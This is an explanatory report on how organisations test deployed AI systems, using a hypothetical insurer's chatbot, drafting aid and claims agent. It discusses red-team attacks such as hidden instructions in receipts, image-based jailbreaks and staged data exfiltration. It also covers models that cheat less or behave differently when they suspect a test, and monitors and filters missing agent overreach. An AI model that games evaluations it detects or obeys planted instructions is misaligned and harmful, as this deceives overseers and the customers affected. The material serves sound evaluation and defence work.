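The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes this problem of external validity, whether results hold outside the test, from construct validity, whether a test measures the intended concept. It also warns that automation can push evaluators towards measuring what a machine can score easily. Hateful language, for example, is much easier to score than unfair treatment. The insurer's chatbot could be polite to everyone and still steer customers with foreign names towards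 more expensive policies, and the hate test would miss it. To find out, the insurer would have to send the chatbot pairs of questions that differ only in the customer's name or nationality, then compare the advice.

NFHA reached a similar conclusion from its housing test, which looked for racial steering, the practice of directing buyers to different neighbourhoods according to race. It found that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, in choosing what to measure. NFHA made this point in response to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and was open for comment until March 31. The draft covers how to choose, run and report benchmark tests, and its intended audience includes deployers.

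NFHA and 17 other organisations told NIST that its draft of AI 800-2 lacked explicit guidance on discrimination. They asked NIST to recommend tests for unequal treatment and unequal outcomes in high-stakes fields such as housing and lending. They also wanted evaluators in those fields to add human review, red teaming and field testing to automated benchmarks. The criticism seems fair, since a technically excellent test of the wrong thing can reassure people and so do more damage than no test. But even with a much better version of AI 800-2, the insurer would still have to work out how a travel policy could discriminate.

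Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to predicting safety in real use. They cite a finding that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system. That figure is now old, but the problem remains. They give misinformation as an example. An evaluator can judge from an answer alone whether it is false, but needs a study with people to learn whether they believe it, and has to look at the wider setting to learn how it spreads.

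Weidinger and colleagues suggest comparing test results with what happens after release and using the comparison to improve the tests. For instance, AI-generated code might pass every test of whether it runs, but monitoring might show that users often misunderstand and misapply it. The next round of tests could also measure how readable the code is.

Most safety tests also count a refusal as a pass, so a useless chatbot that refused every request would have a defect rate of 0%. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because their questions were harmless, and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of attempts. The insurer should therefore include harmless questions that sound alarming, such as whether a policy covers injuries from an assault abroad, and report refusals next to the defect rate.

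### Inconsistent answers

A chatbot can answer a question well one time and badly the next, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. The insurer sent each prompt once, so it can't tell whether the chatbot always fails on 40 prompts or fails a fifth of the time on 200. Either would produce about 40 failures in a single run.

Whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones affects what the insurer can do about the failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a developer can target a fixed set of failures, but not failures that occur on different tasks each time. The difference also affects what hostile users can do. Repeating an attack word for word achieves nothing if it always fails, but if each attempt has an independent 2.6% chance of working, ten attempts give a 23% chance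 of at least one success.

Kelly and colleagues measured consistency directly with 136 simple tasks, such as counting objects in a picture. Each task had four versions, and each model answered every version six times. The researchers used these results to estimate the chance that a model would get 16 out of 16 answers right, with four answers to each version. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged only 85.8% on this stricter measure. Small differences between models were also larger on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and by 29.4 points on consistent ones.

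Part of this drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers instead of one. Astra got 97.8% of single answers right, and if its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 right about 70% of the time. It got all 16 right 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Averaged across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

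More surprisingly, among the 12 best models, most question families with any failure had failures on only one of the four wordings. In one family, a spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same wording. It produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced only 11. If the insurer tests one wording of its flood question and gets the right answer, it has learned rather little about the others.

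These percentages don't predict how well the insurer's chatbot will perform, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and gave the models no instructions, documents or tools. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the stricter measure for text-only families, but 64% to 89% for families with images. Models were particularly bad at counting objects and reading text in images, which people find easy. The results are therefore more worrying for Deployment C, the claims agent, which has to read receipts and look at photographs of damage.

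The Princeton University researchers studied agents, which makes their results more relevant to Deployment C, although they describe the findings as preliminary. They ran 14 models through more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. The same agent often got different results under identical conditions. Many agents coped with technical faults, such as an unresponsive service, but failed when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. All those models are now at least a year old, so the insurer should repeat the measurement on its own agent rather than assume the same gap.

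In one of their tests, a customer service simulation, the most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund. In a single success rate, a refund that is off by one cent counts the same as one off by $1,000. The researchers therefore want reports to include the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, as well as the average. They also suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. By that standard, the insurer could use such an agent in Deployment A, where an employee checks every letter, but not in Deployment C.

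The insurer can address inconsistency by sending each important prompt five times, in several wordings, and reporting how often all the answers were acceptable. This is simple but costs money.

### Models that suspect a test

Some models notice when a situation looks like a test, and may change their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures, in which suspicion of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The auditors used tools that examine the model's internal activity, so they could also count suspicion that the model never mentioned. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse. Without that information, a reader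 can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

In one small experiment, a model cheated much less often when told that its task was part of a benchmark. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same change, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only fell from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single artificial task.

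In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what most people would fear. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting them in opposite directions.

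This result seems to conflict with the one for Fable 5.2, but both fit the idea that a model's guess about what a test rewards affects its behaviour more than knowing that it is a test. The line in the Fable 5.2 experiment mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which strongly hints at its purpose. If this idea is right, an evaluation could make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and assuming that models always behave better when watched would not correct the result.

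More realistic tests help only up to a point. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the UK government, built a test environment that models could not reliably distinguish from real use when the task was ordinary. When the task tested a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, models that were asked to spot the test still could, because the scenario revealed it even in a realistic environment.

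It may also be getting harder to tell when a model suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people and software catch an agent misbehaving are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Monitors often read the text in which a model reasons about its next step, and evaluators look in the same text for signs that it suspects a test. If that text becomes less informative, evaluators will probably miss more of those signs.

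Most of this evidence comes from advanced agents on long or deliberately tempting tasks. It probably matters little for the insurer's website chatbot, which answers short questions and has few ways to gain from guessing who is asking. A more likely problem is that the public chatbot differs from the tested copy, for example because somebody has since updated the policy documents or changed the filter settings. Recording the exact version and settings with each result, and repeating the test when they change, deals with most of this problem.

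Deployment C is a more serious case because it handles money, works through many steps and meets situations that look like traps. If a claim comes from "John Smith", asks for a round sum and has instructions hidden in the receipt to ignore the payment limit, it is easy to recognise as a test. The insurer could replay old claims with the personal details changed, and add the attack to only a few of them. It could also run the test twice, once as normal and once with a sentence explaining what the test measures. If the agent makes far fewer improper payments the second time, its behaviour depends on what the test appears to measure, and the insurer should be cautious about relying on either figure.

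## What human testing and field testing add

The insurer's automated tests mostly find the kinds of failure that somebody thought to look for. People can find other kinds and judge answers that software grades badly. They can test an application in three main ways.

Human red teaming tests whether and how a determined person can make the application fail. For Deployment C, the claims agent, the insurer might give two of its fraud investigators a week to try to get false claims paid.

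In expert review, specialists check whether the answers are right by the standards of their field. An underwriter who reads the website chatbot's answers will notice if it treats a burst pipe as a flood, an error that an LLM judge may miss because the answer is fluent and quotes a real clause.

Field testing examines what happens when ordinary people use the application for realistic tasks. The insurer could ask 20 customers to find out whether their policy covers a wet basement, then ask what each concluded. If the chatbot's answers were accurate but eight customers still misunderstood their coverage, the insurer would have found a failure that nobody could have spotted by grading the text.

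### Attacks by people

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team, which has existed since 2018. According to the paper, red teaming takes much more human effort than running benchmarks but can reveal harms that nobody has yet defined. In one operation, the team persuaded a language model to take on a scammer's goals and connected it to speech software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. Sending text prompts to the model alone would not have tested that combination.

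People can also build an attack in stages. In another operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to find the names of an application's internal functions. It then planted hidden instructions that got the application to write a script using those functions, and the script extracted private user data. Each step depended on what the team learned from the previous one, so nobody could have written the whole attack in advance as a fixed prompt.

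Some of the weaknesses were much simpler. One model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on an image. An application that processed videos had an outdated software component, which could have let an attacker reach internal systems with a malicious file. This flaw was not in the language model, so a test that grades answers for hate or violence would never have found it. Both cases are relevant to the insurer's claims agent because it accepts photographs and documents from strangers.

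Microsoft's red teamers also play users who mean no harm. They have posed as people grieving or thinking about self-harm to see how a chatbot responded. To look for gender bias, they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss without specifying anyone's gender, then labelled 50 images per prompt by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches a user who did nothing to provoke it, and that most safety research neglects this case. At the insurer, a similar case might be a widow who asks how to cancel her husband's travel policy and gets a cheerful reply about upgrading it.

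These are a company's case studies of its own team, and they don't include a count of the flaws an automated test would have missed. They do show that a standard set of prompts doesn't test for some serious flaws.

However, a red team's score is not a failure rate. If the fraud investigators submit 30 false claims and the agent pays six, the insurer has learned of six false claims that work. It can't conclude that 20% of fraud will succeed, because the investigators chose their attacks and repeated what worked. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic has described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before quantitative tests. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) were harsher in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, arguing that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater".

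Red teamers may also know little about the people who will use the product. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study based on interviews with 15 red teamers, found that they often started work just before release and that few involved ordinary users in their testing. Such a team can end up testing only for the harms its own members think of.

### Review by experts

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, ran the pilot and published its findings in May 2025. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, a bank's email generator and an airport chatbot. Twelve were for staff and five for outside users.

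Each deployer first chose the risks that mattered to it. Deployers chose inaccurate or incomplete answers for 15 of the 17 applications, breaches of the rules for a particular use for nine, and unsafe content also for nine. These priorities differ considerably from what standard safety evaluations cover, and are closer to the insurer's worry about flood cover than to its test for hateful answers.

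Few testers used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check the content safety of public-facing applications. No public benchmark contains questions about one company's internal documents. Ten teams simulated unusual situations, nine used test data specific to the application, and seven used red teaming. Thirteen teams had trouble finding or generating suitable test data.

Experts helped at almost every stage. They narrowed down the risks, labelled correct answers, checked the automated graders and interpreted the results. Their most valuable contribution may have been to the measures. For example, a standard score for summaries may give every fact in a medical report equal weight. But if the summary of a colonoscopy leaves out the number of polyps, a doctor may consider it useless even if it covers everything else well. The insurer in Deployment A could have the same problem if a draft letter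 explained a refused claim perfectly but omitted the appeal deadline.

Experts also have to decide what a measure means. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source documents support an answer, or only that they don't contradict it. If the insurer's chatbot adds that claims usually take five days, and the policy contains nothing about timing, the answer fails under the first meaning but passes under the second.

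Participants used human review and LLM judges for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications each. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours.

The pilot is good evidence of what practitioners do, but it does not show that their methods work. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA chose not to ask for the test results, so they could not compare how many failures each method found.

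### NIST's comparison of fixed prompts, attackers and ordinary users

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST made that kind of comparison in the pilot of its ARIA programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications, and NIST tested them with fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing.

The ARIA pilot had three scenarios. TV Spoilers applications had to discuss a series without revealing what happens after a chosen episode, Meal Planner applications had to suggest food that fits a person's diet, and Pathfinder applications had to give accurate travel advice. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that these tasks stand in for more serious risks. A plot twist, for instance, represents dangerous information that an application should withhold.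 This lets volunteers attack an application without seeing anything harmful, though people seeking spoilers are probably less persistent than people seeking weapons.

The fixed-prompt test, which NIST calls model testing, checked whether an application worked as claimed. It used only three prompts for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. Red teamers had instructions to break the application's rules, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers planned a meal or a trip, or asked about a TV series, and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed.

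Both groups then filled in questionnaires. The red teamers reported how much effort an attack took and whether they had come across harms outside the scenario. The field testers rated the answers and estimated how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, which a test without people cannot measure.

Seven human annotators labelled 508 dialogues, and NIST (2025) combined their labels with the questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10. A higher score means a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable, so an unhelpful answer can raise the score as well as a dangerous one. NIST published these examples:

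| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Pathfinder) | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B (TV Spoilers) | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C (Meal Planner) | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The fixed prompts made A and B look safer than people found them, and C look riskier. An application's overall score is the highest of its three results, so C's 6.30 came from eight prompts. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task.

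Comparing the three results for one application also needs care, because the human tests included ratings that the fixed-prompt test did not, such as one for superfluous information. In field testing, that rating was about 7.4 for all three applications, so it raised every field score but did little to distinguish the applications.

It is possible to make a fairer comparison from the detailed scores. Annotators answered five of the same questions in all three tests, on matters such as rule violations and out-of-date information. The averages for those five questions alone are:

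| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Pathfinder) | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| B (TV Spoilers) | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| C (Meal Planner) | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

A and B still look better on the fixed prompts than in field testing, and C still looks worse. But B's field result drops from 4.29 to 2.88, so most of the gap between its fixed-prompt and field results came from the extra ratings.

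B's field testers rated it 5 out of 10 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but 0 for revealing spoilers. The annotators nevertheless gave B's field sessions 3.26 for rule violations. One possible reason is that NIST also counts withholding information that an application should share as a violation. Another is that people who haven't seen a series can't always recognise a spoiler.

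The second possibility matters for the insurer because a customer who is wrongly told that they have flood cover will probably rate the chatbot as helpful. In the field tests of A and C, too, the testers' ratings were more favourable than the annotators' labels. An underwriter therefore needs to read the conversations after a field test of the insurer's chatbot.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible explanations for C's odd result. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. Problems missed by users can't explain most of the difference, because the annotators' own scores for C were also much lower in field testing. Unrealistic prompts are quite a plausible explanation, since all eight were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July,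 and one asked for them as raw as possible.

The samples were small. Greenberg and colleagues report 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions for the three examples, and they did not calculate margins of error. Some of the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. People did all the grading, so the pilot provides no evidence about how well an LLM judge would have done.

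ARIA suggests that results from a few fixed prompts can make a system look safer or riskier than it is, and an organisation that runs only those prompts has no way to tell which. ARIA does not prove that human testing is better.

ARIA is not a certification scheme, and the rules in Schwartz and colleagues' plan barred participants from advertising that they had taken part. Other organisations can copy its approach. In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October 6, describes a four-stage method for combining several kinds of test into a customised assessment.

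### Whether people are the gold standard

The AI Verify Foundation notes that many people consider human experts the "gold standard" for judging an application's answers. This is fair for some questions, such as whether the insurer's policy covers a burst pipe, where its underwriters' considered opinion is the best standard it has. It is less true of questions on which reasonable people disagree, and even good judges have practical limits.

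People often disagree or can't decide. In ARIA, annotators recorded 741 answers on whether an application had broken its rules: 185 "yes", 445 "no" and 111 (15%) "unable to determine", even on subjects as mild as television plots and recipes. NIST also lists "calibrated" labels, 49 "yes" and 218 "no". Violations make up 18% of these, compared with 29% of the uncalibrated labels when "unable to determine" is excluded. The two sets may cover different dialogues, but the gap is a reason to have annotators agree on the rules before they start.

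People also get tired, while an LLM judge applies the same instructions to the last answer as to the first. Leigh Bates of the consultancy PwC, which sells LLM-based testing tools, makes this point in the Singapore report. Bates adds that human experts are more reliable but that getting statistically meaningful results from them is "nearly impossible". That seems too strong, since the insurer's staff could read 1,000 answers in about 33 hours at two minutes each. This is practical once or twice a year but not after every change to the chatbot.

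Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red teamers may see a lot of disturbing material. They recommend letting red teamers stop when they need to and giving them mental health support.

The costs of automated and human testing are hard to compare, partly because versions of the same AI system can differ widely in price. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested an AI system, ARTEMIS, against professionals who break into computer networks with the owner's permission. Two versions of ARTEMIS found similar numbers of flaws, but one cost about $18 an hour and the other $59. The average US salary in this field works out to about $60 an hour.

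But ARTEMIS produced more false alarms than the professionals, and somebody has to be paid to check them. It also tended to report a flaw and move on, whereas the best professionals kept investigating. On one device, it reported minor misconfigurations and missed a flaw that would have let an attacker run their own code. The comparison is a year old, and AI agents have improved quickly since, so the insurer shouldn't assume the same weaknesses remain.

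Finally, human testing covers fewer cases than automated testing. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) lists slow work, inconsistency and overlooked types of attack among the drawbacks of manual testing. Small field tests can also miss rare failures. If a confusing answer misleads one customer in 10, a field test with 20 customers has an 88% chance of including at least one who is misled. If it misleads one in 100, the chance is only 18%.

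### How much of the work to automate

The best argument for automating more of the testing is that applications keep changing. A red team's findings describe the version it attacked, and the insurer may change its chatbot's instructions the following week. Software can repeat every attack the same day. It can also send the same prompt 50 times to measure how often an attack works, which would be a poor use of a fraud investigator's time.

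Microsoft's red team concluded that it could no longer test everything by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free tool that generates variations of a prompt, runs known attacks and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT helped them find serious flaws faster and cover more risks, but they advise against using such tools to remove people from the process.

Many practitioners have been more cautious. Of the 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters*, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. Bullwinkel and colleagues thought that only people can assess the full range of ways users might interact with an AI system. They found LLM judges adequate for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. Both sources date from 2025 or earlier, so neither is strong evidence about what current models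 can do, and the gap between simple and specialised tasks may have narrowed.

One limit of automated evaluation is that it doesn't measure what real people understand and do, as a field test does. A better model might imitate a confused customer more convincingly, but the insurer could only check the imitation by comparing it with real customers.

So it makes more sense to divide the work by task than to choose between people and software. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes automating some tasks, having people do others with AI's help, and reserving the rest for people. The insurer could rerun known attacks automatically, have its investigators use AI to invent new ones, and leave its underwriters to decide which errors are serious.

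The table compares the methods that it could combine.

| Method | Question it answers | What it finds well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | How often does the application fail on these prompts? | Known failures, and the effect of a change | Misses whatever nobody wrote down |
| Automated attacks | Can software find a way to make it fail? | Many variations on known attacks | Can produce false alarms that people must check |
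| Human red teaming | Can a determined person make it fail, and how? | New attacks and combinations of weaknesses | Slow, and does not give a failure rate |
| Expert review | Are the answers right by the standards of the field? | Plausible errors and missing essentials | Experts have little time |
| Field testing | What happens when ordinary people use it? | Misunderstandings and unhelpful answers | Small samples, and users can miss errors |

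For the website chatbot, a small field test is a good place to start, because it also improves the automated tests. A language model can turn the 20 customers' questions into hundreds of variations. In the Singapore pilot, the testing company Guardrails AI did something similar for Changi Airport's chatbot. Airport staff helped it describe different types of traveller, and it then used both human ideas and software to generate many realistic questions.

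The claims agent first needs testers who deliberately try to make it fail, because its most expensive failures will probably come from people who are trying to cause them. The insurer already employs investigators who know how those people work.

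## How evaluation works with filters, permissions and human review

An evaluation cannot stop a bad answer by itself, so the insurer also needs other controls, such as filters, limits on what the application may do, and employees who read its drafts. Controls are complementary when one catches or limits failures that another lets through, so two filters that miss the same answers are not complementary, even if each works well alone.

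Microsoft announced its safety evaluations together with filters, a detector for unsupported statements, templates for system instructions and monitoring tools. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of protections for agents, likewise treats safeguards as complements rather than alternatives, because each has gaps that others may cover. The insurer has five main kinds of safeguard to choose from, not counting organisational measures such as staff training, and an evaluation can help it find the gaps in each.

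### What each control does and misses

System instructions are text that the developer sends to the model ahead of every conversation. The insurer could tell Deployment A, its drafting aid, never to cite an exclusion that isn't in the customer's policy. Microsoft has found that even small changes to these instructions can significantly affect quality and safety, so whoever writes them should run the same test prompts before and after each edit. The comparison might show that a new sentence reduced invented exclusions but made the letters colder in tone. Even well-tested instructions may not be followed by the model. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls them "Pretty Please" prompts and argues that real defence in depth needs more than system instructions and extra safety training.

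The owner of a runtime filter needs an evaluation to measure the share of unsafe answers the filter misses and the share of safe answers it wrongly blocks. A filter may also miss harms its makers did not have in mind. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that four dedicated filter models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models but could miss more of the harms they did not cover. In one of its examples, a model with few false alarms passed a slur-free statement that public schools should not admit disabled children. A filter for hateful language would also pass a polite letter that cites an invented exclusion.

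Grounding gives the drafting aid trusted documents to work from, here the claim file and the policy, which makes unsupported statements less likely. Testing retrieval and groundedness separately lets the owner of the document collection see which step went wrong, but neither test will detect that the policy itself is out of date.

Ordinary software outside the model enforces limits on tools and data. The drafting aid can open one claim file at a time and has no connection to the mail system, so it cannot send a letter, whatever text the model produces. A severity score provides almost no evidence about whether such a limit works. The insurer's security team needs to test it by having the application request a forbidden file or action and confirming that the software blocks the request. The same test runs can show which permissions the application never uses, so the team can remove them. The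 application can still cause harm within its limits, for example by drafting a misleading letter about the right claim.

With human approval, a person decides before the system acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator does this. The agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

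Evaluation can direct a reviewer's attention. Microsoft suggests that if tests show an application is less accurate with numbers, its developer should mark the numbers in its output so that people check them. But testing the application alone doesn't measure how well the reviewer works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in the output and counting how many the reviewer catches, rather than overlooks or approves without reading.

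### The arithmetic of a drafting aid

Suppose that Deployment A drafts 100,000 letters a year and that, without a filter, 2.6% of them are unsafe because they would insult customers or mislead them about their claims. This rate is an assumption, although it equals the corrected rate for the website chatbot. The insurer then adds a filter that can check drafts for both problems.

Of the 2,600 unsafe drafts, the filter misses 10%, so 260 reach an employee. If the employee misses 20% of those, 52 unsafe letters go out:

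**2.6% × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.052%**

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule for layers of defence and states that multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. For the insurer, this means that employees must spot unsafe drafts that passed the filter as reliably as they spot unsafe drafts in general.

The filter and the employee may well not fail independently, because the filter will tend to catch crude errors and let through fluent, plausible ones that a busy employee is also likely to miss. If employees miss 60% of the unsafe drafts that pass the filter, 156 bad letters go out, or 0.156%, which is three times the first estimate.

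The insurer could easily overlook this, because the employees' overall miss rate might still be 20%. If they read all 2,600 unsafe drafts in a trial without a filter, they might miss 156 of the 260 that the filter would have passed, but only 364 of the 2,340 that it would have caught. Those 520 misses are 20% of the total. In the worst case, they would miss all 260 drafts that the filter passes, and human review would add nothing to the filter. The insurer therefore needs to know how often its employees miss errors in drafts that have already passed the filter.

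### Testing with the filter on

The insurer can avoid some guesswork by testing the application with the filter on. In this example, 0.26% of the drafts would come out unsafe. That figure already reflects the combined effect of the model, its instructions, the documents and the filter, including any tendency for them to fail on the same cases.

The 0.26% already includes the filter's effect, so the insurer should multiply it only by the share of unsafe drafts reaching employees that they miss. If they miss 60%, the result is again 0.156%. Multiplying 0.26% by the filter's 10% miss rate would count the filter twice and give 0.026%, a tenth of the true rate at which unsafe drafts reach employees. This mistake is easy to make if one team provides the test result and another takes the miss rate from the supplier's specification.

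To measure that share, the insurer could mix unsafe drafts that have passed the filter into the employees' normal work and count how many they approve. It would need to stop the planted drafts from reaching customers.

Failures become rare when the filter is on, which makes them harder to measure. A test of 1,000 drafts would contain only two or three unsafe ones. The LLM judge's false flags could easily outnumber them, so someone would have to read every flagged draft. The insurer would also need a much larger test to estimate the failure rate well. Testing with the filter off is better for finding out what goes wrong, because it produces ten times as many failures to study.

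The argument for using several layers has three premises: no single layer catches everything, different layers fail on different cases, and the extra protection outweighs the drawbacks of adding layers.

### Does every layer miss something?

The evidence on filters supports the first premise. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 filter models on questions and answers in English and Chinese. The most balanced filter for final answers missed 10.6% of unsafe answers and wrongly blocked 14.8% of safe ones. Some others blocked a great deal of safe material, and some let through far more unsafe material. The insurer's assumed miss rate of 10% is about what a good filter achieved on this test.

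These rates may not carry over to claims letters. Almost half of the answers in the test were unsafe, and two of the four models that wrote them had been altered to suppress refusals. A letter about a broken window should be much easier to recognise as harmless, but content filters of this kind do not check for invented exclusions.

Filters for agents' actions have a similar record. besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports tests of a classifier that Anthropic uses to check the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks. It also missed nine of 52 actions (17%) that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

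A published miss rate may also assume that a person will review some actions. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), safeguards could allow an agent's action, block it, or refer it to a person. One LLM judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches, but 9.8% if they didn't. The 1.4% figure is fair only if the person who receives the referral makes the right decision.

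Human reviewers also miss many errors. The study closest to the insurer's drafting aid is *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 didn't adequately address the errors, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

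That is a miss rate of 65% to 75%, so the insurer's 60% looks more realistic than its 20%. The study was small, and claims employees who check one type of letter all day might do better. They might also do worse, because the study had no filter to remove the easy errors first.

A larger experiment, in a less similar setting, involved coding agents. hyrax.dev reports that Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into the permission requests that 1,053 testers were reviewing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making a case for its own product, and testers have less to lose than people working on their own files, but only a very large bias could explain the whole gap.

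Another experiment, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), had a less extreme result. Participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that an agent asked them about, depending on how the permission system worked.

The main objection to the first premise is that some limits are nearly perfect. Without a connection to the mail system, the drafting aid has practically no chance of sending a letter by itself, and a filter to catch attempts would waste money. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, reply in effect that every safety technique depends on something fallible, such as the people who write its code. An administrator could connect the mail system by mistake. This possibility is a good reason to test the limit after each change, but it doesn't show that the insurer needs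 a second layer against every failure.

### Do the layers fail on different cases?

Dung and Mai show how much depends on the second premise. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail on the same cases, the combined failure rate is still 10%, and nine of the protections add nothing. Their paper is about techniques for making advanced AI models safe, but the same arithmetic applies to an insurer's letters.

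Yang measured how often real safeguards miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard should have blocked. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of them. Both judges missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the roughly 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

A judge combined with fixed rules did much better. The rules are 174 text patterns that use no language model. Alone, they missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, but together with one of the judges they missed only 1.3%, about the rate expected if the rules' misses and the judge's were independent.

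Yang found no clear advantage in using a second judge from a different company to reduce overlap with the first. Similar training may be part of the reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree even when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, so using more accurate models may not solve the problem.

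Shared difficulty can have the same effect even without shared training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap came from difficult cases and how much from similarities between the models.

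Yang's text rules missed 52.9% of a set of cases they were not designed for, including cloud services and databases, so a few such rules can't be assumed to be enough. The rules and the judges overlapped more on another team's cases. The study included no human reviewers and nobody who adapted their behaviour to get past the safeguards.

Human reviewers can rely on a model too much, which links their errors to the model's even though they do not share its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. At the insurer, an employee who knows that a draft has passed the filter may read it less carefully.

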